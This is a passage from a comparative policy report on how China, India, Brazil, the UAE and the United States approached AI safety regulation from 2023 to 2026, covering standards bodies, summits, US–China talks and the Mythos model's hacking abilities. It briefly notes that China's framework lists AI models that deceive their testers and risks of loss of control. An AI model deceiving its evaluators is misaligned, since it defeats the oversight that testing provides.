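The CAC is the most important of them for AI safety because it can stop a product from reaching the public. It is also close to the top of the Party, since it is the office of a commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. Over about two years it has extended its work from political content to cyberattacks, psychological harm and AI agents.

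TC260 turns these concerns into procedures. Its Framework lists the risks, and its working groups use the list to plan technical standards. Companies test their products against those standards, and the CAC can make compliance a condition of registration. Addressing a risk named in a voluntary document can therefore become a legal requirement without a new law or regulator. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), more than 350 representatives of over 200 organisations attended the AI safety working group's meeting in May 2026, where they discussed 16 proposed national standards.

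The industry ministry's approach is closer to that of the Japanese and Korean institutes. CAICT invites companies to register their models for testing in June and July, then issues certificates and publishes the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026). The NDRC, which coordinates all this work, is mainly responsible for economic growth. Sheehan writes that the leadership gave it the coordinating role after ChatGPT exposed an alarming gap with the United States.

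The origins of CnAISDA fit the imitation explanation better. In 2024 China did not want to be left out of the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to Sheehan, foreign contacts told Chinese officials that the country would need its own institute to be considered. Parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it, and the government eventually settled on an association of existing organisations, which he understands to be under the NDRC. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

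CnAISDA debuted at a side event of the Paris summit. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* noted at the time that CnAISDA's website was only in English. Some of the association's members test models for dangerous abilities, such as advising on how to make dangerous chemicals, but the association as a body does not. The international network of AI safety institutes launched without China.

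### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and TC260 translates it both ways. The committee's Chinese name includes *wangluo anquan*, which its English name translates as "cybersecurity", while the English title of its *anquan* governance framework uses "safety". The Party's concept of national *anquan* is broader. It begins with political security, meaning above all the continuation of Party rule, and extends to the economy, food and culture.

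The word *anquan* can therefore leave unclear who is in danger. The *anquan* risks in the Framework include models that invent facts, models that deceive the people testing them, and answers that contain illegal information, but also foreign export controls that could cut off China's supply of chips. An English reader who sees the title may expect a document about accidents and catastrophe, and may not expect it to cover a trade dispute.

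The breadth of the word *anquan* also makes commitments hard to interpret. A Chinese official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* may mean preventing a pandemic, a data leak or criticism of the Party. Scientists worried about extinction and censors worried about chatbots can support the same wording, which helps it get through the bureaucracy. Foreign analysts who count mentions of "AI safety" in translated documents will probably overestimate how many concern severe harm.

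The more specific terms *shikong* (loss of control) and *zainanxing* (catastrophic) are a better guide. Both appear in the opening principles of the 2026 Framework, where TC260 calls for research on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. The Five-Year Plan, which far outranks the Framework, names no severe risk of this kind.

The ambiguity also complicates comparisons with Britain. When the British government shifted its emphasis from safety to security in 2025, it renamed AISI, and the change was widely noticed. Chinese officials could shift their emphasis in either direction without changing any names, because the Chinese word anquan means both safety and security.

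### Scientists who have the leadership's ear

China does have people who resemble the British advisers. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, is the country's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Xi has praised his work in a public letter. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said, "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

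Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethical norms, which called for AI to remain under human control at all times. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, runs a Tsinghua centre that has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 statement on extinction and has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

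They developed much of their case with Western researchers. In October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, leading Chinese and Western scientists signed a letter in Oxford calling for coordinated action against uncontrolled frontier AI. Yao helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where experts from both sides have published several warnings of existential risk. He and Xue also co-wrote an article on extreme AI risks in the journal *Science*, and three Chinese scientists helped oversee the international report that Bengio chaired. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, a month before the Third Plenum, Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, talked with Chinese panellists about a Chinese safety institute, and several welcomed the idea.

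Singer and colleagues call these scientists policy entrepreneurs and regard CnAISDA as a significant victory for them. They also read a 2025 speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing the leadership. Academics in China have a recognised route to power, since leaders use them as advisers and university presidents are usually Party officials. This evidence gives the network explanation some support in China too.

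The scientists have had much less influence on institutions than the British advisers. Hogarth and his colleagues obtained a budget and staff to test models, whereas the Chinese scientists obtained an association with no clear powers, and testing before release stayed with the CAC. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025) argues that the CAC keeps its influence over AI through TC260 and that academic debate has a limited effect on policy. This may understate the scientists' influence, because the Framework's passages on deception and loss of control closely resemble their warnings. They seem to have raised the concerns, while the existing bodies decided how to respond.

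### Talks with Washington

An account from Fudan University traces official talks on AI between China and the United States to Joe Biden and Xi's meeting in San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met once, in May 2024. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Direct talks on AI safety resumed only after Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed to set up a government dialogue. The abilities of Anthropic's Mythos had put the subject back on the agenda, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) reported that Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important results.

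Xi visited the White House on 24 September and argued for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements, both printed in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the American one refers to "Super Intelligence (SI)" and the Chinese one to "AI". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the American wording does not refer specifically to machines that surpass people. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government did not use it.

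Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, and Xi urged the two countries to address its risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Such an agreement would go well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024, although the evidence for it is Bessent's account.

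Sheehan points out that any such dialogue is difficult because the Chinese officials who have experience talking to Americans often lack real power at home, while those with power often lack the experience or the wish to talk. The diplomats who led the Chinese side in 2024 could not compel companies to test frontier models. The CAC could, but it focuses mainly on domestic matters.

### Conviction, control or diplomacy

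The scientists' concern is almost certainly sincere. Yao and Zeng gain little at home from predicting extinction, and they have said much the same to Chinese and foreign audiences. The leadership's motives are harder to establish.

Some evidence suggests that leaders and officials take catastrophe seriously. Early in 2025 one of the seven most senior men in the Party warned the World Economic Forum in Davos about unrestrained AI competition, and official plans for emergencies and public safety mentioned AI safety, according to AI Safety in China (2025). Those plans are instructions for Chinese officials, so they would do little to impress foreigners. In July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time. The Framework also describes misbehaving models in specific, technical detail, which a government interested only in censorship would not need.

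Other evidence supports political control as the explanation. China's earliest and most detailed binding rules covered AI that affects what citizens read and watch. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) also describes the state's growing use of AI in domestic security and in policing cyberspace. But control and safety are sometimes compatible. The system that makes companies test for forbidden opinions could also make them test whether their models help with biological weapons, and no other state in this comparison had built such a system by 2023.

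The argument that diplomacy drives China's AI safety work is strongest for CnAISDA, which was launched abroad, has an English website and has no domestic duties. Singer and colleagues conclude that the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and recommends narrow talks combined with the greatest possible pressure through export controls. Xi gives up little by calling for cooperation as long as Trump refuses global rules. However, the release of version 3.0 of the Framework ten days before Xi's White House visit is weak evidence of a diplomatic motive, because TC260 also published the first two versions in September, to coincide with the annual national cybersecurity week.

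The ranking of risks suggests that the leadership's concern about AI safety is limited. AI Safety in China reported that a major state think tank had rated loss of control a medium-to-low priority. According to People's Daily Online's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), the government's July 2026 action plan on AI covers eight areas, from data and computing power to ethics, but does not name safety as one of them.

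China still lacks an AI law, and passing one could settle part of the question. In March 2026 Concordia's analysts thought a comprehensive law was not imminent. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the NDRC, promised to speed up work on one, along with safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Scholars at Zhejiang University had published a proposed text the month before. The officials drafting the law will have to decide whether developers must test for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, as they already test for political content.

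## India, Brazil and the UAE and the case for access and development first

Most governments, unlike China's, have no domestic frontier developer to test, and many of them see AI catastrophe as a problem for the states that do. India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but then focused on other priorities. India paid for computing power and for models in its own languages, Brazil drafted a law to protect people's rights, and the UAE invested in the American AI industry.

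According to the development explanation, such governments have more urgent uses for their money than preventing a distant catastrophe, and they suspect that the states leading in AI will write safety rules to suit themselves.

### A safety agenda written elsewhere

Indian officials start with people's unmet needs. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute in Singapore, describes a policy called "AI for All", which aims to use AI to improve public services, farming, health care, schooling and access to banking. The government wants India to be a developed country by 2047. On this view, slowing AI down also does harm, because clinics and schools would get useful tools later. Analysts told CNA in *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) that wider adoption and its consequences are a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown, since the country is not yet pushing the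 frontier.

These governments' next concerns are jobs and dependence on foreign companies, which make them suspicious of rules written elsewhere. Safety rules usually require tests, documents and specialist staff. Companies that already sell models around the world can afford these, but a start-up in Bengaluru would have to pay for them before it had earned anything. Whoever designs the tests also decides which dangers they cover and in which languages. The safety institutes' joint exercises support that complaint, because Hindi and Telugu were among the languages in which their automatic scorers were least reliable.

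The best evidence for this position came in June 2026, when the American government used export controls to make Anthropic stop foreigners from using Fable 5, then the company's latest model, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. Indian companies temporarily lost a tool because of a decision their own government had no part in. The Indian government began planning AI infrastructure under domestic control so that any later restriction would do less damage.

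The argument is weaker against rules on developers. The EU's strictest duties apply only to the largest models, so a newcomer could grow considerably before they applied to it. A testing body with no power over companies would cost an Indian start-up nothing.

### India's mission and its institute

The IndiaAI Mission is the main instrument of Indian AI policy. It began in 2024 with about 103 billion rupees over five years, a little more than $1 billion, and subsidises computing power, datasets, training, start-ups and Indian models. One of its pillars, Safe and Trusted AI, is meant to produce tools suited to India's "unique socio-economic and cultural landscape" (Vikaspedia, *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation*). This pillar received about 0.2 per cent of the money in the breakdown the government gave parliament in December 2024.

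Spending on the rest of the mission has also been slow. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government budgeted 20 billion rupees for 2025–26, cut the figure to 8 billion, and set aside 10 billion for 2026–27. Even if officials spend all of that, the mission will have used less than a fifth of its total budget after three of its five years. Over 85 per cent of the subsidy for computing power has gone to Indian generative models. By February 2026, the government had chosen 20 proposals for such models and developers had launched three, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*. One of the three, from Sarvam AI, covers 22 Indian languages.

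Low spending on safety doesn't prove that India had decided against it, since the government also underspent on what it wanted most. The share of funding each area was assigned in the original plan is better evidence of the government's priorities.

India had advocates for a safety institute. In December 2024 the government told the upper house of parliament that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the scope and working model of one (Rajya Sabha, 2024). The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, unveiled the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit and in the same week that France created its own institute. As in Canada and Singapore, the summit may explain the timing of the announcement better than the decision to create an institute.

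The institute uses what officials call a hub-and-spoke model instead of a central laboratory like Britain's. Universities, research bodies and companies join the hub and take on projects under the mission's safety pillar, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The same announcement offered Indian users more than 18,000 of the processors that train and run AI models.

Fourteen months later the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) counted ten themes and eight projects. The projects are probably the same eight that the government had listed for parliament before the institute existed, on subjects such as bias, privacy, explaining a model's decisions, and making a model forget part of its training data. Forgetting could help remove knowledge of weapons from a model, but most of this work belongs to AI ethics. India was also not among the ten founding members of the international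 network, so its researchers did not take part in the joint tests as members.

The distributed institute seems to have left little impression at home. In October 2026, twenty months after the minister announced it, the Hindustan Times published an opinion article titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The article uses the fear of foreign rules to argue for testing, warning that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world and India will have to accept their definition.

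### The Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first in the Bletchley series to take place in a developing country. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a Carnegie Endowment essay collection, Singh traces how the discussion moved from existential risk at Bletchley to a focus in Delhi on what AI does for people in practice. The organisers divided the subject into seven themes, which they called chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth.

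The closing declaration, printed in full in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The passage closest to the subject, on secure and trusted AI, endorses security in AI systems, voluntary measures led by industry, technical solutions and policies "that enable innovation". It also mentions the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or the thresholds for severe risk that governments had committed in Seoul to agree on. Its passages on access are fuller and include a charter, also voluntary, on spreading basic AI resources more widely.

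The embassy lists 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91. India, Brazil and the UAE all signed, as did China, Russia, France, Britain and the United States. Britain and the United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. Britain complained then that the text was too vague, and the Delhi declaration is even vaguer.

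The signatures are weak evidence of any one country's policy, since the government that founded AISI gave the same endorsement as governments with no safety policy. They do show a trade-off across the summits, because the list of signatories grew from Bletchley to Paris and again to Delhi while each new text covered severe harm less than the one before. India left out severe harm, the subject on which the series began, and so made the series matter to governments that had found nothing in it for them.

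### Brazil's bill and the people who shaped it

Brazil has come closer to a general AI law than India or the UAE, but concern about severe harm was not the reason. A commission of jurists wrote a draft in 2022 that drew heavily on European ideas, according to RedeGN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it the next year as bill 2338/2023.

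Supporters of Brazil's AI bill saw AI mainly as a threat to people's rights. Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups, argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) that without regulation AI would perpetuate structural discrimination in society, along with racist and colonial perspectives. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported that the version the Senate approved on 10 December 2024 bases a system's risk level on its effects on human life and fundamental rights. Such a law could cover a powerful general-purpose model, but regulators would first ask whom it treats unfairly.

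Businesses also had a say. When Brazil's Federal Senate listed the guests for one hearing on how to classify risks, all four had ties to companies or business groups, including the software industry's association. Senators had proposed almost 200 amendments by the time the parties reached a deal.

The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, since March 2025. A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025, according to the research group Data Privacy Brasil (2025). The executive then sent its own bill to create a national system of AI governance, which Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to consider alongside the Senate's text. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote because deputies were still drafting and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação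 da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

By July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections. Meanwhile, companies faced immediate and severe AI requirements from the electoral court, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Brazilian institutions could evidently act quickly on an AI harm they already saw as their responsibility to prevent.

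Brazil's AI bill was still before the Chamber of Deputies on 1 October, with 37 other proposals attached, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). In November the bill's rapporteur, the deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was calling for flexible governance, as Borges reported in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). On 3 December he presented Brazil as a model for the world at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to PB Agora's *Nos EUA, Aguinaldo Ribeiro defende Brasil como referência no cenário global* (2026).

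Brazil fits the development explanation less well than its grouping with India and the UAE suggests. Access and growth matter in the debate and help explain the delay. But the Senate was willing to burden companies, including Brazilian ones, to protect citizens' rights, which it ranked above protection from severe risks.

### The Emirati bargain

The UAE has more money than India or Brazil and a more direct strategy. In 2017 it appointed what its embassy in Washington calls the world's first AI minister, and it also founded a university devoted to AI. Since then it has mostly invested. *United Arab Emirates*, a country profile subtitled "Fueling AI Aspirations with Capital", puts the total investment at many tens of billions of dollars and possibly more than a hundred billion, although the government publishes no precise figure.

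Much of the UAE's money has gone to American companies. In September 2024 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, joined Microsoft and the asset manager BlackRock in a fund for data centres that could reach $100 billion, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. Microsoft also invested in the other direction, putting $1.5 billion into G42, the Emirati national champion, that April, according to the same paper. In January 2025 MGX joined OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate plan for data centres in the United States. MGX has also bought a stake in Anthropic, according to the promotional site UAE Preferred.

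In May 2025 the partners announced Stargate UAE, a version of Stargate in Abu Dhabi with a cluster that would draw one gigawatt of power. G42 builds it, and OpenAI and Oracle operate it, according to *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) on Mohamed bin Zayed's website. In return, the UAE invests in the American side of the project. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* stresses that the partners worked out the deal in close coordination with the US government.

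*United Arab Emirates* records that safety is one of eight principles in a 2024 Emirati policy framework, which also include fairness, transparency and sustainability. Security gets much more attention because the UAE's whole strategy depends on Washington's permission to import advanced chips. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, who said in January 2026 that the company had spent over two years showing American firms that it was a reliable partner. It also describes the voluntary steps G42 took to win that trust. These steps protect chips and models from theft or diversion, but the UAE leaves testing whether a model is dangerous to its American partners.

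### Income, laboratories and advocates

Low income cannot explain why all three countries give AI safety low priority. The UAE is about as rich per head as Britain. Kenya is poorer per head than India but joined the international network and wrote test tasks for it. China and Brazil have similar incomes per head but very different policies on frontier models. Money does limit what a government can do once it is interested in AI safety. Kenya, for example, had to run its tasks on Singapore's platform.

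The lack of a frontier laboratory explains a little more. Governments without one can't call in a local chief executive, as Sunak could with Demis Hassabis, and they get less from a testing body if developers won't give it their models. But Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and Australia all founded institutes without a leading laboratory. The UAE has fairly ambitious developers, two of which promised in Seoul to publish plans for severe risks, but its government has not founded an institute.

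The explanation based on the supply of officials and advocates fits these cases best, especially Brazil. Lawyers and rights groups there had worked on data protection for years before ChatGPT and, as in Kingdon's model, had a proposal ready when politicians wanted one. Nobody in Brasília had a comparable draft on severe risk. In India, advocates of a safety institute got a hearing, but the ministry in charge of spreading AI decided what form the institute would take. Independent campaigners have little room to operate in the UAE, and its leaders' AI advisers are mostly investors and engineers.

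The shortage of advocates is also the hardest of the three causes to check, because it may be a result of low priority, since researchers and funders go where ministers listen. The big funders of AI safety work have also concentrated on Britain and the United States, so specialists in Delhi or São Paulo had fewer ways to make a career in the field.

### Exposure without a laboratory

A country can be harmed by a dangerous model it didn't build. An attacker can use a foreign model against an Indian bank, and a flaw in widely used software affects Brazil too. By the summer of 2026, this argument had appeared in the Indian press. The Business Standard column *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) treated frontier AI as a systemic operational and geopolitical risk and argued that India needed its own capacity to evaluate models.

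The government was already acting on part of this. On 3 July an official said that India was in talks with the United States about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). India wanted to test its critical digital infrastructure for weaknesses. A state that had treated frontier safety as a matter for others now needed a foreign company's model, and a foreign government's consent, to learn how vulnerable it was.

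Exposure alone does not show that a national testing institute would help. If AISI finds a fault and the developer corrects it, Indians benefit without paying, and India might do more good by spending its money on repairing software. But this works only if foreign testers look for faults that matter in India. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who runs technology at the testing firm AiEnsured, said that tests for India had to cover its languages, accents, castes and religions. He wanted a regulator that could delay a release. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who heads another company, thought rules on models were too heavy for a country that is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He preferred binding rules on uses such as hiring and credit until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a system causes systemic harm. Both wanted India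 to be able to test AI independently.

Ministers moved more slowly. In December 2025 the government told parliament that India needed no single AI law, and it named harms such as bias and exclusion. In July 2026 S. Krishnan, the top official at the IT ministry, pointed out that the United States, once the most vocal opponent of regulation, now controlled access to frontier models, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). In September the government still saw no reason to slow down.

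On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month, with safety as its most important point. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reported that he meant mainly deepfakes and the effects of deployed AI on people. Two weeks later he said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that required legislation, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he didn't say what had changed his mind. India's income and its lack of a frontier laboratory had not changed in those ten months, so neither explains the shift.

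On 5 December, after telling the American government, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The next day Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that India's paper on deepfakes would be late. If officials are rewriting it to cover frontier models, India is moving towards AI safety in the British sense. But they may simply have missed the deadline and used the AI developments as an excuse.

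## The United States from 2023 to 2026 and the force of alarming events

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump repealed the executive order that American AI safety policy was based on. On 2 June 2026 he signed his own order, which invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release. There was no national election in between, so the same president and party were in power throughout. But in April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computers that the company did not release it to the public.

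If the events explanation is right, even a party that dislikes AI safety should respond each time there is a bad enough shock. Trump's officials, like India's ministers later in the year, changed course while their country's wealth and AI industry stayed much the same.

### The Biden order and a small institute

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised Joe Biden's White House that outsiders would test their models before release. Biden's executive order of 30 October made part of that promise mandatory under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president call on industry for national defence. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold the EU agreed that December. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, their protection of the weights and the results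 of their safety tests.

ChatGPT and scientists' warnings had worried officials before Biden signed his 2023 executive order on AI, but no accident prompted it. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president found more to worry about in a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. Ben Buchanan, who helped to shape the policy, had come from a Georgetown University research centre that Open Philanthropy funded. The network explanation could therefore help explain the American case too, and alarming events explain the 2023 policy only if a successful product launch counts as one.

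The US AI Safety Institute, which had $10 million, joined NIST when budget limits had left many of the agency's buildings below acceptable standards, according to *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models, and by December it and AISI had jointly tested one model from each company.

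All of this was easy to undo. Congress had approved a little money but had not written the institute or the reporting duty into law, so the next president could end the duty with a signature, and his commerce secretary could remake the institute.

### How safety became the other party's cause

Trump had campaigned on repealing what his side called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation" (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left shortly after the inauguration. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future would be won "by building" and not "by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the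 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Biden's order was easy to attack because it ran to more than a hundred pages and covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as biological weapons, so a Republican who objected to one part had a reason to repeal all of it. Trump also had the support of technology investors who saw safety rules as a way for established companies to shut out newcomers. One of them, the venture capitalist David Sacks, became his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In October 2025, a month after Anthropic endorsed a Californian law on frontier developers, Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic also hired several former Biden officials, including Kelly, which Goldman thinks may have soured its relations with Trump's team.

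Campaigners on the left in Britain had made much the same charge of capture through fear two years earlier, so the accusation can evidently come from either side of politics. American conservatives took it up because the people warning about AI had worked with a Democratic president.

The Trump administration ended the compulsory reports but kept the testers, so Axios overstated the change when it wrote that the administration had spent its first year dismantling every meaningful safety effort of Biden's. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for risks to national security. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The partisan label applied much more to the word "safety" and the people who used it than to the practice of testing.

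### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures went further than Congress during these years. California's law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

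New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It follows the Californian model closely but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois started by regulating particular uses of AI. In 2025 it banned therapy by chatbot, and since January 2026 it has restricted the use of AI in hiring where it results in discrimination. Those laws belong to AI ethics, and frontier developers had little reason to oppose them.

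Alarming events are a poor explanation here, because both frontier laws came before Mythos. After Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, he asked a group of academics for advice, and legislators based the next bill on their report. Advocacy groups that had worked on the first bill also worked on the second. This resembles what happened in Britain in 2023 more than a reaction to a disaster.

Washington responded by trying to stop the states from regulating AI. Congress twice failed to limit state AI laws in 2025 because members of both parties objected, according to NOTUS, a US political news site. In December Trump signed an order instructing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but four months later his officials were planning to test AI models before release.

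### Mythos reaches the Treasury

Anthropic said that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser that the makers did not know about. The company gave selected technology firms and banks access to it through Project Glasswing, instead of selling it, so that they could repair their software first. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

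*Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable as Mythos in both OpenAI's own tests and AISI's. With a second developer soon reaching similar results, the warning was harder to dismiss as marketing, and officials could no longer treat the problem as peculiar to one company.

The administration needed Anthropic, which was awkward because the Pentagon had just declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models without restriction. On 30 April the White House blocked Anthropic from admitting more firms to Project Glasswing. By early May it was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the Pentagon's designation and use Anthropic's new models. The government was therefore deciding who could use a frontier model before it had written any rule for doing so.

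CAISI seemed the natural place to run a more regular process. In early May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. But its leadership was unstable. Commerce had appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director in April and dismissed him within days, and officials elsewhere in the administration complained that nobody had told them of the appointment. His successor, Chris Fall, lasted a few months. CAISI also had to take down the announcement of its new agreements while the White House settled its own plans, according to Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*.

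### The order of 21 May and the order of 2 June

The next step was supposed to be an executive order making early access routine. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television on 6 May that new models should go through a process like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him. The draft order was much milder, letting developers choose whether to give national security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release.

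Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May in front of the heads of the leading companies. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*). Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had telephoned Trump that morning. He had reportedly told officials earlier that week that he would not oppose the order. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies building advanced models, also called. Trump told reporters that the order might get in the way of the American lead over China.

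Sacks had a serious argument. He feared that a voluntary review would become a licence in practice, that it would delay each release, and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, makes the related argument that an administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions, which may start with safety and extend to what a model may say.

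Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a 90-day wait is a real drawback in a fast race, and that CAISI might not have the staff to review every model. They note that companies released six in a recent three-month span. But they think the wait is justified because, without an agreed process, the government would still interfere, through private channels and on terms that changed from case to case.

The administration was divided. Bessent and his allies wanted the order. Commerce wanted CAISI to keep its lead on testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to take it over. The industry was also divided, with Anthropic and OpenAI favouring voluntary review. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists had written to the president to demand compulsory testing before release. Their letter came from Humans First, a conservative group that fears AI will replace people.

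On 2 June Trump signed a version of the order that differed little from the one he had cancelled. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, finds two notable changes in the part on frontier models. The new version cut the early access period from 90 days to 30, although some in the industry had asked for 14, and added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits the shorter period to Sacks, who also resisted colleagues pressing for a compulsory scheme.

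The text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a procedure in stages:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, and may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
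4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

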